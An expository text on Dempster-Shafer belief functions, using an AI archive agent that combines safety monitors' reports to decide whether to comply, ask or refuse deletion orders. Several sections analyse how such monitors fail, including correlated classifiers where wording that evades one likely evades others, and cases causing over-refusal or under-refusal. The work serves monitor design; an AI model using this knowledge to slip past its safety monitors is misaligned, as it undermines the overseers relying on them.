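Masses can help show what people disagree about. Lohn considers skeptical forecasters, who put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.001, and concerned forecasters, who put it at 0.25. Both groups could have the same belief in extinction, 0.0005. The skeptics might put 0.4995 on survival, while the concerned group puts 0.0015 on survival and leaves 0.998 uncommitted. They would then disagree only about the evidence against extinction.

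### Two monitors that disagree

Dempster's rule combines mass functions from independent sources. The agent multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two sets have in common. If they have nothing in common, the product goes to the conflict mass, *K*. The agent discards *K* and divides everything else by 1 − *K*, so that the total is again 1. For any nonempty set *A*:

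m(*A*) = [sum of m₁(*B*) × m₂(*C*) over all pairs whose overlap is *A*] ÷ (1 − *K*)

Suppose one monitor puts 0.8 on harmful and another puts 0.8 on harmless, and each leaves 0.2 uncommitted. There are four products:

| | Second monitor: harmless, 0.8 | Second monitor: uncommitted, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor: harmful, 0.8 | Contradiction, 0.64 | Harmful, 0.16 |
| First monitor: uncommitted, 0.2 | Harmless, 0.16 | Uncommitted, 0.04 |

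The conflict mass is 0.64. Dividing the other products by the remaining 0.36 gives 0.444 for harmful, 0.444 for harmless and 0.111 uncommitted. Belief in harm is therefore 0.444, and the plausibility of harm is 0.556.

The rescaling makes sense if 0.8 is the chance that each monitor is working. Before they report, there is a 64% chance that both are working. If they contradict each other, they can't both be working. The remaining possibilities are that only the first works, only the second works, or neither does, with probabilities in the ratio 4 to 4 to 1. Each monitor therefore has a 56% chance of having failed. In the Bayesian model of the lawyer and the privacy officer, each also had a 56% chance of having guessed when harm and harmlessness started out equally likely.

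But rescaling also makes strong conflict look like a known even risk. The stronger the two opposing monitors are, the narrower the final range becomes:

| Mass each monitor commits | Conflict mass | Belief in harm | Plausibility of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.487 | 0.513 |

The values in the last row are almost identical to those for the log in which half the instructions were harmful. An agent that saw only the belief and plausibility would therefore have no reason to check whether a monitor was broken. It has to store the conflict mass separately to know when to check.

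The conflict mass can be above zero even when two sources agree completely. If half of the instructions in each of two independent logs are harmful, Dempster's rule gives a conflict mass of 0.5, because it counts "harmful" from either log combined with "harmless" from the other as a contradiction. The agent therefore needs to know which masses produced the conflict as well as how large it is. Lotfi Zadeh's example shows that rescaling can give much stranger results, and several alternative rules handle the conflict mass differently.

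### Adding the base rate

The two monitors leave the agent near 50%, while the Bayesian agent that saw one flag and one clearance returned to its base rate of 5%. Most of this difference arises because the first calculation leaves out the base rate, rather than because the two theories disagree.

Suppose the agent adds the base rate as a third source, with mass 0.05 on harmful and 0.95 on harmless. Before rescaling, the monitors' combined masses were 0.16 on harmful, 0.16 on harmless and 0.04 uncommitted. The base rate's mass on harmful combines with the monitors' harmful and uncommitted masses, so harmful gets 0.05 × (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.01. Similarly, harmless gets 0.95 × (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.19. Dividing each by their sum, 0.20, gives 5% and 95%. No mass is left uncommitted, so the belief and plausibility of harm are both 5%.

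Pearl (1990) points out in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that if one source is an ordinary probability distribution, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with plausibilities in place of likelihoods. A flag with a mass of 0.8 gives harm a plausibility of 1 and harmlessness a plausibility of 0.2, for a likelihood ratio of 5.

An agent that leaves out the base rate can refuse many harmless instructions. After one flag and no clearance, its belief in harm is 0.8, above the 0.7 threshold for refusing. If it includes the 5% base rate, the probability of harm is only 21%, so the agent should ask.

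The formalism itself makes some difference. A monitor that works 80% of the time and flags everything when it fails will flag all harmful instructions and 20% of harmless ones, so a likelihood ratio of 5 is correct. A monitor that works equally often but flags at random when it fails has a likelihood ratio of 9, like the monitors in the Bayesian example, so one flag should raise the probability of harm to 32%, not 21%. Reliability alone therefore does not determine the right mass, and a designer would have to give the second monitor a mass of 0.889 to match Bayes' rule.

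Pearl asks why anyone needs belief functions if they can multiply likelihoods instead, though he grants that masses match the way people report evidence. Someone who says "I think this is harmful, but I'm only 20% sure" usually means to raise the listener's suspicion. Treating the remark as a mass of 0.2 on harm raises a 5% base rate to about 6%. An agent that started at 50% and treated the remark as a 20% probability of harm would become less suspicious.

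### Bounds on a probability or a measure of support

Adding the base rate moved the answer to 5%, far below the range between the belief of 0.444 and the plausibility of 0.556. That range therefore does not bound how often such instructions are harmful.

In *Two Views of Belief* (1990), Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin explain the difficulty by separating two interpretations of a belief function. It can be a generalized probability, which gives lower bounds, or it can represent evidence, which turns one probability into another, as when a flag raises a probability from 5% to 21%. It makes sense to update a generalized probability when new facts arrive, but Dempster's rule makes sense only for combining evidence. Halpern and Fagin argue that many of the problems other researchers had found came from confusing the two interpretations.

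Pearl uses a puzzle about three prisoners to show what can go wrong, and the puzzle can be adapted to the archive. Investigators want exactly one of three files, A, B or C, and each has a 1/3 probability of being the one they want. An employee has ordered the agent to delete A. The agent asks a lawyer who knows which file the investigators want to name a file other than A that they don't want, and the lawyer names B.

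If the investigators want C, the lawyer had to name B. If they want A, the lawyer could have named either B or C, and the agent does not know how the lawyer would choose. The probability that they want A therefore lies between 0, if the lawyer would always name C given that choice, and 1/2, if the lawyer would always name B. Dempster's rule instead gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 1/2, as though the agent knew how the lawyer would choose.

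The rule would also give 1/2 if the lawyer had named C. Belief that A is the wanted file therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the lawyer says. Pearl thinks this violates a basic principle of reasoning, the "sandwich principle". If two opposite assumptions lead to two degrees of belief in a claim, belief without either assumption should lie between them. An agent that breaks this principle could change its action after merely imagining an answer, or pay for useless information.

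Shafer replied that he had chosen the name "belief functions" to distinguish them from probability bounds. Pearl wanted the probability that a claim is true, whereas belief gives the probability that the evidence proves it. Shafer argued that sometimes nobody can construct a convincing probability that the claim is true. For example, an agent may have a good idea of how reliable a witness is but no good statistics on the event the witness describes.

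Shafer pointed out that Bayesians can also get the puzzle wrong if they ignore how the information reached them. A Bayesian who learns only that nobody wants B, and does not model the lawyer's choice, will also move from 1/3 to 1/2. Shafer rejected the sandwich principle as a general rule because updating on a fact is strictly justified only when the agent knows in advance what it might learn. Following Nic Wilson, he noted that sets of probabilities can violate the principle too.

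Shafer's reply answers criticisms that treat belief functions as bounds, but the archive agent still can't use its losses to decide whether to refuse. Those losses justify refusing when the probability of harm is above 0.7, but 0.444 is the probability that the evidence *proves* harm.

Pearl's other objection is to how belief functions handle if-then rules, which are common in safety policies. Suppose a deletion is harmful with certainty 0.9 if a legal case is open and with certainty 0.7 if no case is open. Belief in harm should then be at least 0.7, whether or not a case is open. The usual way to encode these rules assigns 0.9 to "no open case, or harmful" and 0.7 to "open case, or harmful". Together these two statements imply harm, so Dempster's rule gives harm a belief of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is lower than the certainty of either rule. If the designer splits the open cases into more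 types and gives each its own rule, belief in harm falls further.

### Converting belief into a betting probability

In Philippe Smets's transferable belief model, an agent holds and combines its beliefs as mass functions, and converts them into a single *betting probability* only when it has to act. The model does not treat belief as a bound on a hidden true probability, and Smets did not suppose that one existed. He blamed most of the errors in the literature on people who applied Dempster's rules to every belief function without asking whether the rules were appropriate.

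The conversion divides the mass on each set equally among its members. Grabisch and Yasar (2024), in *Frequentist belief update under ambiguous evidence in social networks*, give the formula:

BetP(*x*) = sum of m(*A*) ÷ |*A*| over every set *A* that contains *x*

Here |*A*| is the number of possibilities in *A*. For the two conflicting monitors, the betting probability of harm is 0.444 + 0.111 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Total ignorance also gives 0.5, as does the log in which half the instructions were harmful. The archive agent therefore asks in all three cases. For a single decision, converting the masses to a betting probability removes the distinctions they preserved.

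The distinctions return when more evidence arrives. Grabisch and Yasar note that two people with the same betting probabilities can have different masses underneath, and can therefore react differently to the same news. Suppose a new monitor puts 0.5 on harmful and leaves 0.5 uncommitted:

| Evidence before the new monitor | Betting probability before | Betting probability after | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
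| Log with half harmful | 0.50 | 0.667 | Ask |
| Two conflicting monitors | 0.50 | 0.679 | Ask |
| None | 0.50 | 0.750 | Refuse |

The ignorant agent reacts most strongly because it has no evidence of harmlessness to set against the new flag. This result depends on the requirement in Smets's model that the agent wait until after the flag arrives to convert its beliefs into probabilities. If it had turned its ignorance into a 50% probability beforehand, it would have ended at 0.667 and asked.

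Even if an agent waits until the moment of decision to divide the mass, its choice still depends on how the designer lists the possibilities. Dividing the mass equally brings back the principle of indifference, so an agent with no evidence refuses if the designer splits harm into three kinds, but it asks instead if the designer lists harm as a single item.

Smets also left contradictory products on the empty set instead of discarding them and rescaling, so the two monitors' 0.64 stays there. *Describing and Quantifying Contradiction between Pieces of Evidence via Belnap Dunn Logic* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2023) treats this mass as possible evidence that the truth is missing from the frame. That explanation suits a frame of specific harms, because the monitors may have encountered one that nobody listed. If the frame is *harmful* and *harmless*, which cover every case, a faulty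 monitor is the more likely cause.

### Learning norms from people

Researchers have used belief functions to help robots learn which actions people permit. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle attach a belief and a plausibility to each norm, such as "talking is permitted in the library". They showed people pictures of everyday places and asked whether particular actions were allowed there. An algorithm went through the answers one at a time, starting from total ignorance, with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

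They moved the range part of the way toward each person's answer instead of using Dempster's rule, so one dissenter could not change the range much. They also took the first view of belief functions, treating each range as containing the true probability.

| Norm | Share of people who agreed | Range learned when sure of the location | Range learned when unsure near the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading permitted in library | 1.00 | 0.63 to 1.00 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
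| Talking permitted in library | 0.42 | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
| Walking permitted in boardroom | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |
| Using computers permitted in boardroom | No data | 0 to 1 | 0.13 to 0.99 |

In the third column, the width of each range reflected how much data the algorithm had, and disagreement between people affected only the range's position. With no data on computers in the boardroom, the range stayed at 0 to 1. The range for talking in the library, on which people were split, was as wide as the range for reading, on which they all agreed.

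The last column shows a more serious problem, a range that is narrow but wrong. This simulated agent could not always tell whether it was in the library or in the boardroom, where everyone permitted talking, so it counted some observations toward both places. The extra data narrowed its range for the share of people who permitted talking in the library to between 0.57 and 0.78, but the actual share was 0.42. An agent that treated narrow ranges as reliable would have trusted this range more than the correct, wider one.

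Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus (2024) consider learning from what people say. In their example, a visitor to an island wants to know whether people there have to wear shoes in public. A friend who lives there says that nobody has to. Later, a barista whose boss has just scolded him shouts at a customer to put shoes on.

The frame has three members: obligatory, optional and forbidden. The friend's remark rules out "obligatory" but does not distinguish between the other two, so it puts 0.9 on "optional or forbidden". The barista was under pressure, so his remark puts only 0.3 on "obligatory". The conflict mass is 0.27, and rescaling the remaining mass gives 0.863 on "optional or forbidden", 0.041 on "obligatory" and 0.096 uncommitted. A Bayesian visitor would have to decide how to divide the friend's support between "optional" and "forbidden".

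Olson and Forbus argue that a visitor learning a community's norms cannot supply the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires, because the visitor has no statistics about what strangers privately believe. But the visitor can estimate how often people are honest in a given situation by imagining being in it. Shafer's argument for belief functions therefore applies to norms, because the visitor has good information about how honest people are but little about the norms themselves.

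They then set out requirements for any rule that combines such testimony. Agreement should strengthen a conclusion. The order and grouping of the statements should not matter. Counting the same statement twice should add nothing, and no single speaker should be able to override all the others. Finally, the agent should never accept two incompatible norms at once.

Dempster's rule counts a repeated statement as new evidence, and it lets a statement given full certainty override any that conflict with it. If an agent gives the friend a mass of 1, the barista's remark has no effect. Olson and Forbus therefore make the agent reserve some doubt about every speaker, 0.1 by default, and keep track of which statements it has already counted. To satisfy the last requirement, the agent accepts a norm only if the average of its belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. "Optional or forbidden" narrowly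 passes, with an average of 0.911.

Olson and Forbus proved these results about the method but did not test it on real testimony. They acknowledge that a new AI system would lack the social experience needed to judge people's honesty. A visitor who can judge a barista's honesty probably also has some idea of how common shoe rules are, which weakens their argument about missing probabilities. Even a rough base rate could change the result as much as it did for the monitors. The method also learns what a group believes, which may not be right, and they advise against using it to guide an AI's actions without separate moral constraints.

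### Recording conflict separately

Rescaling erases conflict. Smets keeps it by assigning it to the empty set, but this suggests that something is missing from the frame. Another approach treats conflict as a normal state of the evidence. The logician J. Michael Dunn proposed describing the information about a claim with four numbers: support, opposition, ignorance and conflict. Bílková and colleagues combine this idea with belief functions, using a logic in which the information can support a claim, contradict it, do both or do neither.

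For the archive agent, the four numbers distinguish the three kinds of uncertainty that a probability of 50% conceals:

| Evidence | Support for harm | Opposition | Ignorance | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log with half harmful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two conflicting monitors | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

A company could use the last number, the conflict, to decide when a person should inspect the monitors. It should measure the conflict before adding the base rate as a third source. Adding the base rate raises the conflict to 0.80, because its values of 0.05 for harmful and 0.95 for harmless partly contradict whatever either monitor reports.

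## Paradoxes of combining conflicting evidence

When two monitors disagree about whether an instruction is harmful or harmless, Dempster's rule leaves an agent with a probability of harm near 50%, so it asks for clarification. When there are three or more possibilities, the same rule can make the agent certain of one that both monitors rated very unlikely.

### Zadeh's example

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh described this problem in a 1979 memo and returned to the theory in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In his example, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, a concussion or a brain tumor. One doctor assigns a belief of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a tumor. The other assigns 0.99 to a concussion and 0.01 to a tumor. Combining their beliefs with Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1, or certainty, that the patient has a tumor.

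The archive agent can get into the same position. Suppose an instruction to delete records has three possible explanations: sabotage, which is harmful, and a privacy erasure or a test exercise on dummy records, which are harmless. Monitor A assigns 0.99 to sabotage and 0.01 to a test exercise. Monitor B assigns 0.99 to a privacy erasure and 0.01 to a test exercise.

| | Monitor B: erasure, 0.99 | Monitor B: test exercise, 0.01 |
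|---|---|---|
| Monitor A: sabotage, 0.99 | Contradiction, 0.9801 | Contradiction, 0.0099 |
| Monitor A: test exercise, 0.01 | Contradiction, 0.0099 | Test exercise, 0.0001 |

The conflict mass is 0.9999. The only remaining product is the 0.0001 assigned to a test exercise, and dividing it by 1 − 0.9999 gives 1. The agent becomes certain that the instruction is a test exercise and complies without asking. If monitor A was right about sabotage, complying is an under-refusal.

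The error can also make the agent refuse a harmless instruction, because the result depends on which possibility both monitors allow. Suppose A assigns 0.99 to a test exercise, B assigns 0.99 to an erasure, and each assigns the remaining 0.01 to sabotage. The agent would then assign sabotage a probability of 1 and refuse, although both monitors assigned a 99% probability to the instruction being harmless.

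The paradox is more dangerous when the monitors report different kinds of harm. Suppose monitor A gives sabotage a weight of 0.99, monitor B gives fraud 0.99, and each gives a test exercise the remaining 0.01. Both monitors give harm a weight of 0.99, but Dempster's rule makes the agent certain that there is none. A designer can prevent this by merging the kinds of harm before combining the reports. Each monitor then gives 0.99 to harmful and 0.01 to harmless, and the rule gives harm 0.9999. Merging does not help in the case of sabotage and erasure, because monitor B gives harm a weight of exactly zero.

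The zeros produce the paradox. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the shared possibility ends up certain whatever positive weights the two sources give it, so the agent would be just as sure of a test exercise if each monitor had given it one in a million or one half.

### Is the rule at fault, or the inputs?

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose the monitors' numbers are likelihoods, so that monitor A's report has a probability of 0.99 if the instruction is sabotage, 0.01 if it is a test exercise and 0 if it is an erasure. Multiplying A's likelihoods by B's gives 0 for sabotage, 0 for an erasure and 0.0001 for a test exercise. Base rates can't change the result, because zero times any base rate is zero. Marvin Cohen pointed out this equivalence in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (1985).

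Cohen also reports Shafer's defense of the rule. If both experts are perfectly reliable, the conclusion is correct, because one has ruled out a concussion and the other meningitis, so only a tumor is left. Real experts are rarely perfectly reliable, so the mistake was to enter their opinions as though they were.

Rolf Haenni made a similar argument in 2005. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for belief functions, develops it by giving each doctor a separate frame, the set of diseases that doctor considered. The doctor who put all belief on meningitis and a tumor had not considered a concussion, which is different from excluding it. The guide then adds the assumption that the patient has one of the two diseases the doctors settled on. Dempster's rule now assigns 0.9801 to "meningitis or concussion" and 0.0001 to a tumor.

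In *DSmT* (2006), Jean Dezert and Florentin Smarandache reject Haenni's attempts to rescue the rule. One attempt let a patient have several of the diseases at once, but Dezert and Smarandache reply that the problem remains when the possibilities cannot overlap, such as remainders of 0, 1 or 2 when a number is divided by 3. Haenni also reduced each doctor's reliability by 20%, and they ask why 20% and not 15% or 22%.

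They add that sources can conflict without being unreliable. One professor may call a student very good and another may call the same student very bad, and both may be right if one is judging mathematics and the other English. This example is weaker than it looks, because the professors are answering different questions. A designer should record the two reports in separate frames, as the R Project's guide does for the doctors, before choosing a rule to combine them.

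Some researchers who work with belief functions accept part of the criticism. Wilson (1993), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, derives the rule from a set of assumptions but considers it unreasonable for at least some ordinary probability distributions, which is the form the doctors' opinions take. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, suggests that the theory may not be meant for problems with mutually exclusive possibilities and that it suits a detective weighing clues better than a gambler. That would rule out using it for much of what an agent needs to decide, since an instruction is either harmful or harmless.

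Dempster's rule makes more sense when each source can veto an option. *Multi-Agent Preference Combination using Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2011) uses an extension of the rule to help a group choose something that everyone can accept. If one cook refuses to eat celery and another refuses to eat carrots, broccoli is a sensible choice even if neither likes it much. Jøsang warns against confusing this with combining evidence. If two monitors each reject the explanation of a deletion order that the other rates most likely, a compromise explanation does not become the most likely one as a result.

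Shafer's defense is therefore right about the arithmetic, but it depends on every zero in the inputs meaning that something is impossible. A zero from a classifier is rarely proof of that. The classifier may have rounded down a small number, or its designer may have left that possibility off its list.

### Discounting each monitor

Discounting removes the zeros by reserving some of each source's mass for the chance that the source has failed. With a 10% discount, monitor A puts 0.891 on sabotage and 0.009 on a test exercise, and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Monitor B does the same with erasure in place of sabotage. The products that survive are:

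- sabotage: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891
- erasure: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891
- test exercise: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.001881
- uncommitted: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

They add up to 0.190081. Dividing by this total gives 0.469 each for sabotage and erasure, 0.010 for a test exercise, and 0.053 uncommitted. The betting probability of harm is about 0.49, so the agent asks, though it would refuse if it could not ask.

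Even a tiny discount resolves the paradox. If each monitor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having failed, the three explanations each end up with about a third of the mass. Certainty about the test exercise depended on assuming that neither monitor could fail.

The size of the discount matters little if it is the same for both monitors. Sabotage gets 0.48 with a 5% discount and 0.44 with a 20% discount, so the agent asks in both cases. This largely answers the question of why Haenni chose 20%. A company can also estimate the discount from how often each monitor has failed in the past.

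Small differences between the monitors' discounts matter much more. When Cohen discounted one expert by 1% and the other by 2%, their favored explanations got 0.656 and 0.325. Cohen found this sensitivity disturbing. The roughly two-to-one ratio is reasonable, since the second expert is twice as likely to have failed, but designers can seldom measure such small failure rates accurately. If the company discounts monitor A by 1% and monitor B by 5%, sabotage gets 0.82 and the agent refuses. If it swaps the discounts, sabotage gets 0.16 and the agent asks.

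Cohen's deeper objection is that Shafer's method requires the agent to judge each source's reliability before seeing what the sources report. People trust two experts less when they contradict each other, so Cohen tried discounts of about 30%. But the rule already lowers trust in sources that conflict. With a 10% discount, each monitor starts with a 90% chance of working, which falls to 47% after the two contradict each other. Raising the discount because of the conflict, and then applying the rule, would count the conflict twice.

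Conflicting evidence can still be a reason to check the assumptions behind the calculation. Cohen designed a program for interpreting aerial photographs that recorded its assumptions, such as the reliability and independence of its sources, and reconsidered them when the evidence conflicted. An archive agent could similarly check whether both monitors had read the same version of the instruction.

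In *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* (2004), Dezert, Smarandache and Khoshnevisan argue that discounting evidence before combining it cannot solve every problem with the rule, and that checking the level of conflict is not a principled way to decide when to trust the result.

### Other rules for the conflict mass

Several researchers changed the rule instead of the inputs. Most of their rules start from the same four products but handle the contradictions differently.

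*Yager's rule* moves all the conflicting mass to the frame, so the agent treats conflict as ignorance. *Dubois and Prade's rule* moves the mass of each contradiction to the union of the sets that produced it, so a conflict between sabotage and erasure becomes support for "sabotage or erasure". *Smets's rule* leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set. *Murphy's rule* instead averages the sources' masses, then combines the average with itself by Dempster's rule, once for two sources.

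*Proportional redistribution*, which Dezert and Smarandache favor, divides the mass from each conflict between the possibilities that produced it, in proportion to the masses involved. It splits the 0.9801 from the conflict between sabotage and erasure equally. Of the 0.0099 from the conflict between sabotage and a test exercise, 99% goes to sabotage and 1% to the test exercise.

The table applies each rule to two cases. In one case, one monitor assigns 0.99 to sabotage and the other assigns 0.99 to erasure. In the other case, the monitors assign 0.99 to sabotage and to fraud, respectively, both of which are harmful. Each monitor assigns the remaining 0.01 to a test exercise. Only the second row uses a discount. The figures are betting probabilities of harm without a base rate.

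| Rule | Sabotage against erasure | Sabotage against fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0: comply | 0: comply |
| Dempster with 10% discount | 0.49: ask | 0.97: refuse |
| Yager | 0.33: ask | 0.67: ask |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.50: ask | 0.99: refuse |
| Smets | 0: comply | 0: comply |
| Murphy | 0.50: ask | 0.9998: refuse |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.50: ask | 0.9997: refuse |

Smets's rule leads to the same action as Dempster's because converting its result to betting probabilities discards the mass on the empty set and rescales the rest. Smets's rule therefore helps only if the agent checks the conflict mass of 0.9999 before it acts. Long sequences of reports cause another problem. In an example from Dezert and Smarandache, one source allows only A or C, another only A or B, and a third only B or C. Each source rules out one possibility, so after three reports Smets's rule puts all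 the mass on the empty set, and no later evidence can move it. Dempster's rule gives no answer because it would have to divide by zero.

Yager's rule loses useful agreement. If two monitors are each 99% sure of harm but disagree about what kind, the rule leaves the agent with a belief in harm of 0 and a plausibility of nearly 1. Smarandache and Dezert (2004) similarly criticize the rule in *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* for providing little specific information. Dubois and Prade's rule keeps the agreement by assigning a mass of 0.9801 to "sabotage or fraud". In Zadeh's example, it also produces the same masses as the R Project's revised inputs, so critics who replace Dempster's rule and defenders who revise its inputs can reach the same answer.

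Unlike with Dempster's rule, the result of both these rules can depend on the order in which the agent combines the reports. Suppose two monitors each assign 0.8 to harmful, a third assigns 0.8 to harmless, and all three leave the rest uncommitted. If the agent uses Yager's rule and hears the dissenting monitor last, its belief in harm is 0.19 and its betting probability is 0.58, so it asks. If it hears the dissenting monitor second, its belief is 0.70 and its betting probability is 0.84, so it refuses. Dubois and Prade's rule gives the same results here because the frame contains only two possibilities. The agent can avoid the problem by combining all the reports at once, but it then has to store every report and recombine them all whenever a new one arrives.

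Averaging has a different drawback, which is that a monitor with no information still affects the result. If one monitor assigns a mass of 0.8 to harm and another is offline, Dempster's rule leaves the belief in harm at 0.8. Murphy's rule averages the masses to 0.4 and combines the average with itself, which gives 0.64. Uninformative monitors therefore weaken a real alarm and make the agent less likely to refuse when it should.

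Proportional redistribution handles an offline monitor correctly but makes it hard to learn by elimination. Suppose monitor B has checked the company's test schedule, privacy requests and staff logins, and has proved sabotage impossible. The rule still gives sabotage about 0.5 because monitor A favored it. Monitor B's zero is justified here, and an agent that ignores it may refuse a harmless instruction. As with Dempster's rule, the agent also has to record the conflict separately.

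Researchers usually defend a new rule by showing that it gives a more sensible answer to Zadeh's example. The method in *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025), for instance, gives two conflicting possibilities 0.4999 each. Older rules already give almost exactly this answer, so the example cannot show which rule is better. Florea, Dezert and colleagues acknowledge in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* (2006) that proportional redistribution behaves much like an average and resembles Murphy's rule.

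In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tested Dempster's rule by designing a circuit with three lights and two branches and simulating it in software. One branch sent 90% of its current to light A and 10% to light C, and the other sent 90% to light B and 10% to light C. With both branches on, lights A and B each received about 45% of the current and light C received about 10%. They concluded that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. However, the circuit was bound to produce an average because the currents add up. Several lights can be on at once, but only one explanation of an instruction is true, so the experiment does not show how an agent should weigh conflicting reports about an instruction.

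### A second source that changes nothing

*On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Dezert, Wang and Tchamova, 2012) presents a case in which using Dempster's rule only when the conflict mass is low fails as a safeguard.

Suppose a deletion could be a routine cleanup, a privacy erasure or sabotage. One monitor reads the help-desk ticket and assigns 0.7 to cleanup and 0.3 to "cleanup or erasure". Another checks the employee's login and assigns 0.8 to sabotage and 0.1 to "cleanup or erasure", leaving 0.1 uncommitted.

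| | Login: sabotage, 0.8 | Login: cleanup or erasure, 0.1 | Login: uncommitted, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket: cleanup, 0.7 | Contradiction, 0.56 | Cleanup, 0.07 | Cleanup, 0.07 |
| Ticket: cleanup or erasure, 0.3 | Contradiction, 0.24 | Cleanup or erasure, 0.03 | Cleanup or erasure, 0.03 |

The surviving mass is 0.14 on cleanup and 0.06 on "cleanup or erasure". Dividing each by their sum, 0.2, gives 0.7 and 0.3, the ticket monitor's original numbers. The login monitor's strong warning has had no effect, and the agent complies.

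The result is the same for any numbers in this pattern. Suppose the ticket monitor puts *a* on cleanup and 1 − *a* on "cleanup or erasure", and *s* is the total mass that the login monitor does not put on sabotage. The surviving masses, *a* × *s* and (1 − *a*) × *s*, sum to *s*, so rescaling restores *a* and 1 − *a*. The conflict mass is 1 − *s*. If the login monitor puts only 0.05 on sabotage, the conflict mass is 0.05, too low to set off an alarm, and the agent still ignores the warning.

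*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Tchamova and Dezert, 2012) calls this the "dictatorial power" of one source. It also gives the best defense of the rule. The ticket monitor put no mass on any set that includes sabotage, so anyone who fully trusts it must remove sabotage from the frame. The rest of the login monitor's report does not distinguish cleanup from erasure, so it should not change anything. Similarly, a medical test that only detects cancer cannot help a doctor decide between a cold and the flu once cancer has been ruled out.

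Tchamova and Dezert reject this defense because it treats one monitor's partial knowledge as absolute truth and revises the other monitor's report to fit. They argue that both sources should count if they are equally reliable. Pei Wang, a co-author of the 2012 paper, had argued in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1994) that the theory cannot consistently treat probabilities as a special case of belief functions and also use Dempster's rule to combine distinct evidence.

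The rule treats the two reports symmetrically, but only the ticket monitor's report excludes a possibility. The monitors can also be equally reliable without being perfectly reliable. If the company discounts only the ticket monitor by 10%, sabotage gets a belief of 0.29 and the agent asks. Proportional redistribution without any discount gives sabotage a belief of 0.47, and the agent also asks. The case is therefore a good argument against letting monitors exclude possibilities by default, and a weaker one against the rule.

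This failure causes under-refusal when the monitor that excludes a possibility has considered only harmless explanations. It could also cause over-refusal if a monitor was built to recognize several kinds of attack and its frame did not include a legitimate deletion.

### Double counting

Dempster's rule also gives the wrong result when sources agree but are not independent. Suppose a monitor assigns 0.6 to harm and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, the probability that it has failed. If a second, independent monitor reports the same, harm remains unsupported only if both have failed, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Belief in harm therefore rises to 0.84. But if the second monitor is a copy of the first, it fails whenever the first does, so belief should stay at 0.6. With a refusal threshold of 0.7, counting the copy as new evidence makes the AI refuse when it should ask a question.

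An agent will refuse too rarely if it treats copies of a report clearing an instruction as independent evidence. Suppose the base rate of harm is 10%, and a monitor assigns a mass of 0.6 to "harmless" and leaves the other 0.4 uncommitted. Its report lowers the probability of harm to 4.3%, so the agent asks before complying. Counting a copy of the report as new evidence lowers the probability to 1.7%, and the agent complies without asking.

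Different safety classifiers often learn from similar examples, and some learn from labels that the same model produced. If those examples associate the word "purge" with attacks, several classifiers may flag the same harmless cleanup. If the examples leave out a kind of fraud, all the classifiers may miss it. Wording that gets past one classifier also has a good chance of getting past the others.

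Even partial overlap can change the agent's action. In the earlier Bayesian example, two independent flags from monitors that are right 90% of the time raised the probability of harm from 5% to 81%, so the agent refused. If half of each monitor's errors are shared, 85% of harmful instructions and 5% of harmless ones get two flags, so the likelihood ratio of two flags is 17 instead of 81. The probability of harm is then only 47%, so the agent should ask. Two clearances also lower the probability of harm less, to 0.31% instead of 0.065%.

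Monitors can also share a base rate. Suppose two monitors each start from the 5% base rate and, after a flag, report an ordinary probability of harm of 32%. Dempster's rule multiplies their odds, 9/19 × 9/19, which gives a probability of 18%. The two flags together make harm seem less likely than either does alone, because the calculation counts the low base rate twice. Dezert and colleagues cite this conflict with Bayes' rule in arguing that Dempster's rule does not generalize it. A designer can fix the problem by having each monitor report a likelihood ratio and applying the base rate once when combining them.

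When an agent doesn't know whether reports are independent, it can combine them with an *idempotent* rule, under which combining a report with itself changes nothing. Destercke and Dubois describe this as the usual cautious choice. The rule prevents copied reports from adding weight, but it may also leave belief in harm at 0.6 when two independent monitors each assign 0.6, even though their agreement is stronger evidence than either report alone.

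A designer who knows how the sources depend on each other can do better. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* (2003) generalizes Dempster's rule by replacing its products with a joint assignment, which assigns a weight to each pair of reports. For the two monitors at 0.6, belief in harm is 0.6 if they always fail together, 0.84 if they fail independently, and 1 if they never fail together. Pichon (2024) describes other extensions that let designers specify both dependence and different ways a source can be unreliable. All these methods require information about shared failures, which a company can get only by testing the monitors on the same instructions.

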